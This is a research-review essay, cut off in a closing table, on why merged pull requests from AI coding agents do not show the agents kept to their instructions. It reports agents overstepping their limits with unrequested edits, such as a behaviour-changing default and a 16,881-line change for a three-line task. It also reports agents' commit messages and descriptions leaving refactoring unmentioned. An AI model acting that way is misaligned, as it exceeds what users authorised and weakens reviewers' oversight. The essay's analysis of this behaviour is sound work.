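# Why a merged pull request does not show that an AI agent stayed in scope

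## What a merge records and what staying in scope means

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code. People discuss the changes, and a maintainer (a person with authority over the project) either merges them into the main code or closes the request without merging. Since early 2025, many pull requests have come from AI coding agents, which are programs that use large language models to read a codebase, edit files, run tests and submit the result. A pull request is agentic if such an agent wrote all or most of it, regardless of which account opened it.

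AI agents submit many pull requests publicly on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so outsiders can count how often maintainers merge them. The merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number of all closed ones. A merge shows that maintainers accepted the change, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems that the agent stayed in scope, meaning that it did what somebody asked and no more.

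Much of the research draws on one dataset, AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, gathered 932,791 pull requests written by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code across 116,211 projects, with a cutoff of 1 August 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first release, which held about half as many. A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular projects also includes comments, reviews, commits and event histories. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used the dataset's fourth release in October 2026.

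The figure most easily read as evidence of obedience comes from an earlier and smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for pull requests whose descriptions contained the line "Generated with Claude Code", opened between 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released the tool, and 30 April. They found 797, then excluded 54 that were still open and 176 for which they could not find a matching human pull request by the same author in the same project. They compared the remaining 567 with their 567 human matches, across 157 projects. Maintainers merged 475 of the agentic pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the human ones (91.0%). The difference is statistically significant, but it will look small to a reader who expected agents to ignore their instructions. The data cover the first nine weeks of one tool, which has changed a great deal since,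 as have the models behind it.

### From instruction to merge

Suppose an open-source library has a function, `read_date`, that turns text into dates. A user opens an issue (a public bug report or feature request) saying that the function rejects 29 February 2024. A developer on the project types to a coding agent in a terminal, "`read_date` rejects 29 February in leap years, fix it."

The case is invented, but developers commonly give agents instructions this way. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers give Copilot work by assigning it a GitHub issue, Devin takes tasks through Slack or a web page, and developers call Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly from a terminal, an editor or a program. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code wrote 23,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated part, about 71%. When a developer types an instruction into a terminal, it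 reaches GitHub only if somebody pastes it there.

The agent works on a branch, a parallel line of the code, and saves its work there as commits. GitHub stores each commit with its author, time, message and exact changes. In this case the agent makes four edits:

- It corrects the leap-year rule, which is the fix.
- It adds a test that reads 29 February 2024. The project's guide for contributors requires a test with every bug fix.
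- It renames a helper function from `chk` to `is_valid_day`, and updates every place that calls it.
- It changes the default for ambiguous dates, so that 03/04/2025, which used to mean 4 March, now means 3 April.

The agent then opens the pull request and writes the description. Watanabe and colleagues found that agent-written descriptions had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56 for human-written ones. A long description helps a reviewer, but it is the agent's own account of what it did, written afterward. A reviewer cannot tell from a line such as "improves helper naming and date defaults" whether the developer asked for either change.

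Automated checks run next, and GitHub stores whether each one passed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up automatic building and testing. In this case, every check passes because no existing test covers ambiguous dates.

A reviewer now reads the diff, the line-by-line display of what changed, and asks for a second test for the year 1900, which was not a leap year. GitHub keeps the comment along with its author, time and place in the code. The agent does this rework by adding a commit with the new test. GitHub lists the commit on the pull request's page, although a squash merge will later combine all the commits into one on the main branch. The reviewer then submits an approval, a review record that marks the pull request as acceptable and can satisfy the project's rules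 for merging. Finally, someone merges the pull request, possibly using the same account that opened it. The sample record in GitHub's *Pull request 用 REST API エンドポイント*, the Japanese edition of its developer reference, shows the merge as a time and a commit identifier, with no field for the reason.

A pull request also has no field for the instruction given to the agent. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page that reviewers see has tabs for the conversation, commits, checks, changed files and automated code review findings. The API that researchers use to collect the data provides links to the issue record, comments, commits and check results. The closest thing to a request is a separate issue that someone has linked to the pull request, and often there isn't one. Li and colleagues list 4,923 such links for their 33,596 curated pull requests, so at most 15% have a linked issue.

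Records of an agent's session are sometimes available. Since March 2026, each commit by Copilot's cloud agent has included a link to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Some developers also install tools that save their conversations with agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from people who opted in to one of these tools. Its comparison with earlier datasets lists AIDev as having no human prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of that collection with exports from a second tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 projects. These sessions come from volunteers, and Baumann and colleagues warn that theirs are early adopters who may not resemble other users.

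Even a full transcript seldom contains a single clear instruction. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in half of all turns. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* explains how to redirect Copilot mid-session, for example by telling it to use an existing error-handling class instead of writing new code. A message like that changes the original request. Watanabe and colleagues concluded their study by calling for datasets that run from the first prompt to the final merge decision, which anyone checking scope on a large scale would need.

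### What counts as in scope

Scope means what the request asked for, plus what is needed to deliver it under the project's known conventions. An extra edit is any change outside that scope, whether helpful or harmful. An agent overreaches when it makes extra edits or takes other actions its instructions did not cover.

The second half of the definition matters because requests leave most things unsaid. The developer who typed "fix it" did not mention a test, but the project requires one with every bug fix, so the test is part of the job. In a project without that rule, written or understood, the same test would be an extra edit, though probably a welcome one. It is sometimes hard to tell which edits are part of the job. Farrag cites earlier work showing that many coding conventions are unwritten and emerge within a codebase, and notes that some projects now spell them out for agents in context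 files.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines an agent's "effective mandate" as the scope of action that a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. The definition had to be precise enough for a language model to apply when grading an agent's session. The mandate depends on the literal request, any explicit limits ("only touch parser.py"), any permissive phrases, and approvals that the user gave earlier in the session. For each doubtful action, the grader checks whether the task strictly required it, whether a reasonable user who read the full diff would be surprised or annoyed, and whether it crossed a stated limit or only an implicit expectation. Necessary side changes are allowed, such as updating code that a requested change would otherwise break. The agent in the date example also made such updates,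 but the exemption does not apply because they were needed only for a rename that nobody had requested.

On this definition, the diff alone cannot show whether the agent stayed in scope. If the developer had added "clean it up while you're in there", one of Lim and Neo's sample phrases, the rename would fall inside the mandate, yet the pull request would be identical. The new reading of 03/04/2025 would still fall outside, since it changes what the function does. A list of permitted files cannot fully define scope either, because an agent may find out halfway through that the change depends on a file outside the boundary it started with. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) raises this difficulty about its own scheme of written limits. If the leap-year rule turns out to be in a shared calendar module, fixing it there is in scope, even though nobody named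 the module.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, remove a block of code from a finished patch, rerun the task's tests, and count the block as unneeded if they still pass. This cleanly measures whether the block is needed to pass the tests, which is slightly different from whether it is in scope. They acknowledge that code the tests do not need may still serve what the developer intended. They also sensibly leave added tests out of this grading. In the example, everything still passes without the new leap-year test, but the project's rules require it.

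Counting a pull request's purposes is no better a test of whether the agent stayed in scope. Watanabe and colleagues sorted a sample of merged pull requests by purpose and found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agentic ones, against 12.2% of the human ones. The most common pairing was a new feature with tests for it, so a second purpose does not necessarily mean the agent went beyond its task.

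For pull requests that do have an issue attached, there is a ready-made vocabulary. Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request—Issue Alignments*, use a four-way classification that Işık and colleagues devised:

| Class | Resolves the issue fully? | Contains unrelated changes? | In the date example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | No | The fix and its test |
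| Missing | No | No | A fix that handles 2024 but not 2028 |
| Tangling | Yes | Yes | All four edits, as the agent submitted them |
| Missing and tangling | No | Yes | The rename and the new default, with the bug still there |

Overreach corresponds to the two tangling classes. A "missing" pull request does less than was requested and adds nothing extra, so the share of pull requests that are not exact overstates how many contain extra edits. The scheme also compares the change with the issue, which may differ from what the developer told the agent.

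### Three questions that a merge runs together

A maintainer reviewing the date-parsing pull request makes one decision about four edits, but has at least three questions to weigh: whether the agent did only what the developer asked, whether the change is good, and whether the project wants it. The answers differ from edit to edit.

| Edit | Asked for? | Good? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
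| Test for the fix | Yes, through the project's rule | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed helper | No | Yes, the new name is clearer | Mildly |
| New default for ambiguous dates | No | Sensible in much of the world, wrong for users who relied on the old reading | Depends on the maintainer |

A maintainer could reasonably merge all four edits. The bug is gone, the helper has a better name, and a maintainer in Europe may well think the new default overdue. The last two edits are still out of scope. Lim and Neo's grader gives a correct, well-tested but unauthorised change the same score as a botched one that goes equally far beyond the request.

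An agent can also stay in scope and do work that is bad or that the project doesn't need. It might make only the leap-year fix, but do it badly by writing the year 2024 into the code as a special case. Or it might fix the rule properly in the week when the maintainers had decided to replace `read_date` with an outside library. The maintainers would then close the pull request because the project had no use for the fix, not because the agent had overreached.

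Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of GitHub projects in which the owners prioritized code quality, complete tests and fit with the project's goals. The first two concern whether a change is good, and the third concerns whether the project wants it. None of them concerns whether the author kept to a particular instruction, which is unsurprising because the maintainer often has no instruction to compare the change with.

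### The case for reading scope from merges

Still, one could reasonably try to infer from a merge that the agent stayed in scope. Maintainers dislike unrequested changes, with good reason. Goel and colleagues cite research in which reviewers favour small, focused changes and take longer over large ones. Whoever merges an extra edit has to maintain it and explain it to the users whose dates have moved by a month, while refusing it takes only one comment asking the author to take out the rename. If the people who have to deal with extra edits can see every line and easily refuse, then whatever they merge ought to be in scope. On this reasoning, the merge rate would even understate how often agents stay in scope, because some closed pull requests were also in scope and failed for other reasons. Claude Code's 83.8% in the spring of 2025 would then be a lower bound.

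There is evidence for this argument. Altunhan and colleagues report that Işık and colleagues applied the four classes to a sample of pull requests from Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library. Of 163 merged pull requests, 123 (75%) were exact, compared with 9 of the 31 (29%) that maintainers had closed without merging. The sample covers only one project and did not single out agents' work, but the gap is wide and fits the argument.

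Forty of the merged pull requests were not exact. The published totals do not separate the merged ones that did too little from those that did too much. But 30 pull requests in the whole sample contained unrelated changes, and at most 22 of those were among the closed ones. So maintainers merged between 8 and 30 pull requests with changes that the issue had not called for, or 5% to 18% of everything they merged.

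## Extra edits that maintainers accept

In the sample from Transformers, maintainers merged between 8 and 30 pull requests with changes the issue had not called for. They could see every line and could have refused. The date-parsing pull request shows three ordinary reasons why a maintainer might accept such changes.

The maintainer may welcome the edit. They might never have asked for `chk` to be renamed `is_valid_day`, but like that the code is easier to read. Or they may slightly dislike the edit but keep it because removing it is more trouble. Taking out the rename would mean another commit, another run of the checks and another reading of the diff while users wait for the leap-year fix. Or the maintainer may not notice the edit. The new default for ambiguous dates could be a single changed line in a function that the agent had to change anyway, and every check passes.

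GitHub stores the same record in each case. A maintainer who merges the new default authorises it for the project, so 03/04/2025 now means 3 April, and the next agent to work on `read_date` should leave it that way. But the agent made the edit before anyone had agreed to it. Lim and Neo's definition of a mandate includes approvals that the user gave earlier in the session, but an approval covers only what the agent does after it is given.

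Keeping acceptance and scope separate is also useful in practice. If accepting an edit brought it into scope, every merged pull request would be in scope by definition, and the merge rate would not show whether agents follow instructions. People want to know this mainly to predict what an agent will do next time, perhaps in a project where nobody is checking closely and nobody wants the extra edit.

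### Measuring how much of a patch the tests need

Goel and colleagues broke patches into parts in November 2026 to work out how much agents add.

They start with a patch that passes its task's tests and split it into units. A unit is either a continuous block of changed lines in one file or an entire new file. They revert one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place, and rerun the tests. Then they restore the unit and try the next one.

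Necessity precision (NP) is the share of units that the patch needed. For each unit u, let n(u) be 1 if reverting it makes a test fail and 0 if it does not. For a patch with k units:

NP = [n(u₁) + n(u₂) + … + n(uₖ)] / k

A patch scores 1 if nobody can take out any single unit without breaking a test.

Suppose the date patch has five units, only one place in the code calls the renamed helper, and one of the task's tests reads 29 February 2024.

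| Unit | Tests after reverting this unit alone | Needed? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year rule | Fail on 29 February 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Helper's new name, where the code defines it | Fail, because the caller uses a name that no longer exists | Yes | No |
| Helper's new name, where the code calls it | Fail, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| New default for ambiguous dates | Pass | No | No |
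| The agent's own test for 29 February | Pass, because the grading uses its own test files | No | Yes |

Three of the patch's five units were necessary, so NP = 3/5 = 0.6. Goel and colleagues' main measure counts only code units, which gives 3/4 = 0.75 for this patch.

Neither score matches the scope of the patch. Only one of the four code units is in scope, but the method reverts one unit at a time, and reverting either half of the rename alone makes tests fail. Reverting both halves together would leave every test passing.

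### What 18 models added

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' work on a task. The agents used 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Most trajectories (6,728) came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks based on real GitHub issues. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Every patch the agents produced had passed its task's tests. The researchers also graded the patches human developers wrote for the same tasks.

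On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, mostly because of tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for program code alone it was 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developer did. Goel and colleagues count as extra every edit to a test file and any other edit not needed to pass the tests. By that count, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting.

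On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were not needed to pass the tests, compared with 13.6% in a developer's patch. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. These per-patch averages understate the unneeded code for both groups, because half of the developers' patches contain only one code unit, which automatically counts as needed. Across all patches combined, 33% of the developers' code units and about 26% of the agents' were unneeded.

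DeepSWE's longer tasks are probably closer to the work that people now give agents. On these tasks, the average share of unneeded code was about 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers. The mix of extra edits also changed, to 58% code and only 26% tests.

A model's success rate is a poor guide to how much unneeded code it leaves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. A merge rate could mislead in the same way, since it too measures only whether the result was acceptable.

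Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the 3,559 unneeded units they could check changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs similar to those in the issue. For each unit, they had a language model read the issue and the effect of reverting the unit, then write short scripts that call the affected code. They ran the scripts with the unit in place and with it reverted.

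Goel and colleagues then ran the same scripts on the developer's version of the fix. For 35.5% of the units, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the developer had made an equivalent change that no test covered. For 44.6%, the developer's version behaved as if the unit were not there. The researchers call these 1,586 units unrequested changes. They make up roughly a tenth of the code units that the agents wrote and are the study's closest count of extra edits.

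Whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code depends on the test oracle, meaning the check that decides whether a unit was needed. The study used three, each more generous than the last:

| A code unit counts as needed if reverting it… | Agents' average NP | Developers' average NP |
|---|---|---|
| makes one of the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| does that, or undoes behaviour that the developer's patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 |
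| does that, or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the middle oracle, the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. But that oracle favours developers because it compares every patch's behaviour with that of the developer's own patch. Every unit in the developer's patch that has any effect therefore counts as needed, which is why the developers' score is the same in the last two rows. An agent that handles an unusual input differently from the developer loses credit even if its way is just as good. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents add more than people do, though both add something under all three oracles.

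### Why unneeded code can be in scope

A correct leap-year rule has to treat 1900 as an ordinary year. If the agent wrote that exception as a separate block and the tests checked only 2024, the block would count as unneeded, even though the fix is wrong without it.

Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on the true excess. This isn't quite right, because both halves of the rename count as needed. The researchers list such pairs as a limitation of their method.

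Goel and colleagues also compared the measure with where developers had made their changes. Of the code units that the tests did not need, 43% lay outside every function the developer had changed. The measure matches the developers' changes better than patch size does, but most of the code it flagged was in functions that the developer had also changed. Judging whether that code belongs there needs someone who has read the issue. The researchers have prepared 80 units for people to label as required or excessive, but leave the labelling to future work.

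Nobody submitted these patches to a project, so the study measures how much surplus they contain but not how much of it maintainers would accept. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

### Tests and other welcome additions

Tests are the largest group of additions on SWE-bench Verified, and maintainers have good reason to want them. Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had patched, then checked which tests caught them. The agents' new tests caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files. The benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%, but the agents' tests caught more than a fifth of the rest.

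Some extra tests result from other extra edits. In patches that had both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test units referred to names that appear only in the unneeded code. An agent that adds an option nobody requested may well add a test for it too. The tests might be good, but they make the option look like a finished part of the job.

The habit of adding tests also accounts for many of the multi-purpose pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues found among merged Claude Code work. Multi-purpose pull requests made up 39.9% of their agentic sample, against 12.2% for people. In the agentic sample, 9.0% of pull requests combined a new feature with tests, 7.7% combined a bug fix with tests, and another 7.7% combined refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) with tests. If no pull request is counted twice, these three combinations make up about three in five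 of the multi-purpose ones.

The share of pull requests that went out of scope could be lower or higher than 39.9%. It could be lower because a developer who asks for a new feature and an updated manual will get a pull request with two purposes and no extra edits. It could be higher because the categories are broad, with labels such as "fix", "feature" and "documentation". If an agent submitted only the leap-year fix and the new date default, a reader could reasonably label the whole pull request "fix" and count one purpose, even though nobody had requested the new default.

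### Edits that cost more to remove than to keep

A maintainer can easily object to an extra edit, but it can be harder for somebody to remove the unwanted code without breaking the fix. The argument that a merge shows the agent stayed in scope overlooked this work, because it assumed that a maintainer can refuse an extra edit with one comment.

Goel and colleagues tested two automatic ways to remove unneeded code. In the first, a program removed each unit whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This removed about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the units it removed were needed under the middle oracle, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. In the second, a model had to justify each block of its patch or remove it. This broke only 1.8% of the patches, but it found only about a third of the unneeded code.

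A maintainer who knows the project would probably do better than either method, but would still need to check each removal. Removing a harmless rename brings little benefit, so if the pull request already works, it can be sensible to leave the rename in.

Maintainers judge larger additions differently. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two pull requests in which an agent went far beyond a small job. One was for an issue in balatro-rs, an open-source project, where the task was to remove three lines of unused code. The agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. The developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious security flaw in which a program writes data past the space set aside for it.

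In the other case, from celestia-core, the task was to raise a time limit so that an unreliable test would stop failing. The agent added a lot of protective code and restructuring, and a developer replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum." The developers wanted the extra changes removed before the pull request could proceed.

Tian and colleagues do not say whether either project eventually merged the pull request. The celestia-core case supports part of the argument for treating a merge as evidence of staying in scope, since the maintainers saw the extra edits and objected. A maintainer seems less likely to delay a fix over one renamed function. If maintainers respond to how much trouble the extra edits cause, they will tend to stop the conspicuous cases and merge the small ones. A small edit can still matter a great deal. The new date default may be one line long, but it moves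 some users' appointments by a month.

### Edits that go unnoticed

None of these studies asked maintainers whether they had seen everything they merged, so the evidence that extra edits slip past people is indirect.

Goel and colleagues traced each block of unneeded code to the step in which the agent wrote it. The agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units while building the fix itself and another 11% while revising it. Only 154 units came from debugging steps, where leftovers such as forgotten print statements and temporary files are fairly easy to spot. A reviewer therefore has to notice that one condition among several in a plausible fix has nothing to do with the bug. The agents' models also had little success finding unneeded code in their own patches.

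Commit messages don't always reveal refactoring. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits to Java projects, all from agentic pull requests in AIDev. They used a program that detects refactoring by comparing the code's structure before and after each commit, and it found 51,412 instances. More than a third of these (18,801) were in commits whose messages did not indicate any refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that agents were tidying nearby code while working on a feature or a bug.

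The paper's totals imply that 5,789 commits contained refactoring and that 1,882 of those, about a third, did not announce it in the commit message. The true share is probably higher, because a message counted as announcing refactoring if it matched any of 87 patterns, including words as common as "fix", "add" and "change". If an agent renamed a helper in a commit with the message "Fix leap-year bug", the rename would count as announced.

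Maintainers merged 86.9% of the 12,256 pull requests that contained these commits. Horikawa and colleagues give no separate merge rate for pull requests with unannounced refactoring, but given the high overall rate, maintainers probably merged many of them. This does not show that maintainers overlooked the refactoring. A pull request's description may mention a change that the commit message omits, although descriptions also have gaps, and a careful reviewer can find an unannounced rename. The developer may also have requested the change. The figures do show that a maintainer who relied on commit messages would often not learn that an agent had restructured something.

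### People make extra edits too

Readers might object that human developers have always tidied up code while fixing bugs, and that projects are mostly content with the results. On this view, complaining about an agent's rename holds the agent to a standard that nobody applies to people.

The facts behind the objection are sound. Tian and colleagues compared 3,691 usable patches from three agent systems running 12 models with developers' own fixes for the same 128 issues in Java projects. They checked by hand that none of the issues was primarily a request for refactoring. Refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the developers', with an average of 0.66 refactorings per agent patch and 1.75 per developer patch. The models tested are old and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may behave differently. But Tian and colleagues also cite earlier research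 which found that only about half of the code in human developers' bug-fixing commits contributes directly to the fix.

Some of this refactoring is part of the job, such as adding a parameter to an existing function when a fix needs it. For about half of the agent patches that contained refactoring, the developer who fixed the same issue had also refactored something. Tian and colleagues asked two language models to judge whether each of the agents' refactorings was necessary to resolve the issue. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 46% unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. The researchers did not check these judgements against human ones on a large scale, and the gap between the two models suggests that necessary and unnecessary refactoring are hard to tell apart. Neither the 21.43% nor the 39.9% of pull requests with several purposes is therefore a rate of overreach.

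The objection shows that extra edits can be useful. If projects have benefited for decades from people who improve code while working on something else, they have no special reason to refuse the same improvements from an agent. A team could reasonably decide that it wants an agent that tidies up. But even if the edits are good and the project wants them, it remains an open question whether anyone asked the agent to make them.

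The comparison also makes a merge weaker evidence that an agent stayed in scope. Projects had adopted the human fixes in Tian and colleagues' sample, including the 47 that contained refactoring. If maintainers routinely accept unrequested tidying from people, the fact that they merged an agent's pull request does little to show that it contains none.

A developer who maintains a library can usually decide to rename a helper during a bug fix, because they set the limits of their own work. The agent in the example had only the instruction "fix it" and the project's known conventions to define its scope. A team that wants to give its agents the same freedom can say so in the request or in the project's written guidance. The rename would then be in scope from the start, whether or not anyone later merged it.

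## Reviewer rework that disappears from the history

A maintainer who dislikes an extra edit can take it out, or tell the agent to, and merge the rest. The merge then counts in the agent's favour in any merge rate, even though the agent went out of scope and had to be corrected.

Suppose the date-parsing agent saves its four edits in three commits, and a reviewer adds two more commits before merging:

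| Commit | Who made it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Corrects the leap-year rule and adds a test for 29 February 2024 |
| 2 | Agent | Renames `chk` to `is_valid_day` |
| 3 | Agent | Changes the default for ambiguous dates |
| 4 | Reviewer | Restores the name `chk` |
| 5 | Reviewer | Restores the old default |

Commits 2 and 4 cancel out, and so do commits 3 and 5. The net diff, which is the difference between the code before the pull request and the code merged, contains only the fix and its test. The reviewer squash-merges the pull request, so the main branch gains one commit titled "Fix 29 February in `read_date` (#212)". This pull request is exact in the four-way classification when judged by its net diff. Anyone reading the main branch would conclude that the agent had done only what the developer asked.

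### What survives a squash merge

*An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (Coelho and Massoni, 2021) describes GitHub's three ways to merge. An ordinary merge would keep all five commits in the main branch's history. "Rebase and merge" would copy them there under new identifiers. A squash merge replaces them with one. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) gives the example of a feature that takes three weeks, twenty commits and several reviewers, but appears on the main branch as one change by one author on one date.

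The squashed commit may include co-author lines, which name other people or agents who worked on it. In the example, such a line could show that both the agent and the reviewer contributed, but not that the reviewer undid half of the agent's edits. The same two names would appear if the reviewer had only written the test.

Some agents' commits also don't identify the agent. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) reports that Copilot commits under its own account and Claude adds itself as a co-author. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. Codex wrote 2,834 of the 6,774 merged agentic pull requests in that study, so for about 42% of the sample, the authorship lines do not show which work was the agent's and which was the developer's.

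A model can partly reconstruct the original commits from the merged code. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) combined each of 800 runs of consecutive commits from ten Python projects into one diff and asked agents to sort the changes back into commits. The best setup scored 0.46, where 1 means the same grouping as the original developers and 0 means no better than chance. This sorting could help someone separate a rename from a bug fix after both have been merged, but it can't recover an edit that a reviewer removed, because that edit is not in the final diff.

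The steps may also be missing before review begins. Lin and colleagues note that agents often end a session with a single patch that mixes features, fixes, refactoring and tests. If the date-parsing agent had put all four edits in one commit, the reviewer would have had to remove the new default by hand instead of reverting it separately.

### What a force-push erases from the pull request page

Suppose the reviewer leaves a comment asking the agent to drop the rename and the new default, and the agent rewrites its commits instead of adding new ones. It can amend a commit, which replaces it with a corrected version, or rebase a series of commits, for example to combine several into one. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) explains that Git computes each commit's identifier from its content and the identifiers of earlier commits,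 so changing one commit also replaces every commit that follows it.

The agent then has to force-push, which overwrites the branch on GitHub instead of adding to it. Even before the merge, the pull request's commit list shows only one commit, containing the fix and its test. The rename and the new default no longer appear there.

Coelho and Massoni describe a pull request to an Apache project that originally had 12 commits. After a force-push, only one commit could be collected from the pull request. GitHub keeps an event for each force-push that identifies the last commit on the branch before and after. The researchers traced the history from the old last commit back to where the branch began. They recovered 53,915 commits this way, from 16,668 of the 65,006 merged pull requests they had found in Apache's Java projects by August 2019.

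What a researcher can still find therefore depends on how the rework was done:

| Place | Reviewer adds commits, then squash merges | Agent amends and force-pushes, then someone merges |
|---|---|---|
| Main branch | One commit with the fix and its test | The fix and its test |
| Commit list on the pull request page | All five commits | One commit, with the extra edits already gone |
| Review comments | The reviewer's reasons, if they gave any | The request to drop the two edits |
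| Force-push event | None | Identifiers of the old and new last commits |
| Co-author lines | Possibly the agent and the reviewer | Possibly the agent |

This kind of rewriting is common on pull request branches. Rapaport and colleagues compared successive archived copies of 111 million repositories and found that pull request branches accounted for 37.57% of the altered histories. In repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), the share was 56%. They note that developers often rewrite these branches so that a single commit is left to merge.

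Estimates of how many repositories this affects differ widely. Rapaport and colleagues found altered histories in 1.10% of repositories. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026), by one of the three researchers who produced the squash-merging figures, reports force-pushes in 25.47% of 78 million repositories.

Much of the difference probably comes from the method. An archive that copies a repository periodically misses branch rewrites made between copies, and the merged Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied took a median of only 1.23 hours to merge. Mockus instead used GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity that records every push.

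Even that log does not mark force-pushes. Mockus inferred them from breaks in the sequence. If one push leaves a branch at commit B and the next push starts from an earlier commit A, somebody has discarded B. By this method, 10.82% of the commits the study could trace are missing from projects' visible histories. The study's figures cover every kind of branch and do not separate agents from human developers. Since 2026, the log has also omitted the individual commits in each push, which makes it less useful for studying current agents.

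### Rework can hide overreach or imitate it

The merged code makes the agent look more disciplined than it was if a reviewer removed extra edits, and can make it look as if the agent overreached if a reviewer added something.

Suppose the date-parsing agent makes only the leap-year fix and its test. The reviewer thinks `chk` is a bad name and renames it in their own commit. After a squash merge, the main branch has one commit containing the fix, the test and the rename. Anyone who compares that commit with the issue will find an unrelated change, and if they know that an agent opened the pull request, they will probably blame the agent.

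Watanabe and colleagues classed 214 Claude Code pull requests as revised. The revisions included new features in 15.4% of them, tests in 16.4% and refactoring in 27.1%. In one pull request, for the GitHub server that connects agents to its platform, the agent had built a basic way to submit code reviews. A later revision added support for comments spanning several lines, with new parameters, checks and tests. In cases like this, someone who saw only the final diff could easily think the larger feature was the agent's own idea.

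The reviewer may also ask the agent to make the addition. If the reviewer writes "rename `chk` while you're here", the rename is in scope from then on. But the issue still covers only 29 February, so someone comparing the merged changes with it would count the rename as an extra edit.

Reviewers give agents many such instructions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agentic and human pull requests in the same projects. Commands that steer an agent made up 25.92% of people's review comments on agentic pull requests, compared with 1.63% on human ones. The figures do not separate commands that add work from commands that remove it.

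Some rework clearly removes what an agent did. Cynthia and colleagues describe a pull request to polkadot-staking-dashboard in which Copilot made eight commits that moved files and reorganised components. A core developer then made 19 commits, which added 1,154 lines and deleted 1,126. One of these reverted a Copilot commit that the researchers say "caused issues or was not needed". Those two reasons have different implications for scope, because an agent can cause problems while doing exactly what it was asked to do.

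No study here counts how often reviewers remove extra edits. Watanabe and colleagues sorted revisions into categories such as bug fixes (47.7% of revised pull requests) and documentation (29.0%). A commit restoring the old date default could reasonably count as a bug fix. It is therefore unclear which error is more common, and there is no reason to assume the two cancel out.

### How common squash merging is

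Bock and colleagues measured the spread of squash merging in public projects with more than 1,000 commits by looking for commit titles that end with a pull request number in brackets, such as "(#212)", which is GitHub's standard format for squash merges. The share of projects with at least one such commit rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% (132,251 of 341,397) in 2025.

This undercounts the projects that squash, because owners can change the title format, and a squash merge without the number at the end of its title looks like any other commit. But a project counts if it has even one squash merge, so 39% is not the share of pull requests that people squash. Some projects require squash merging, some forbid it, and many leave the choice to whoever merges. The history of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has both squashed and ordinary merges.

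To see how much history a squash could remove, Bock and colleagues counted the commits in every merged pull request in eight large projects that use squash merging at least some of the time, up to May 2026:

| Project | Merged pull requests | Average commits | Share with more than one commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 19,353 | 7.3 | 64.7% |
| Deno | 15,142 | 4.3 | 61.8% |
| TypeScript | 14,877 | 3.8 | 51.7% |
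| Flutter | 48,051 | 3.6 | 48.7% |
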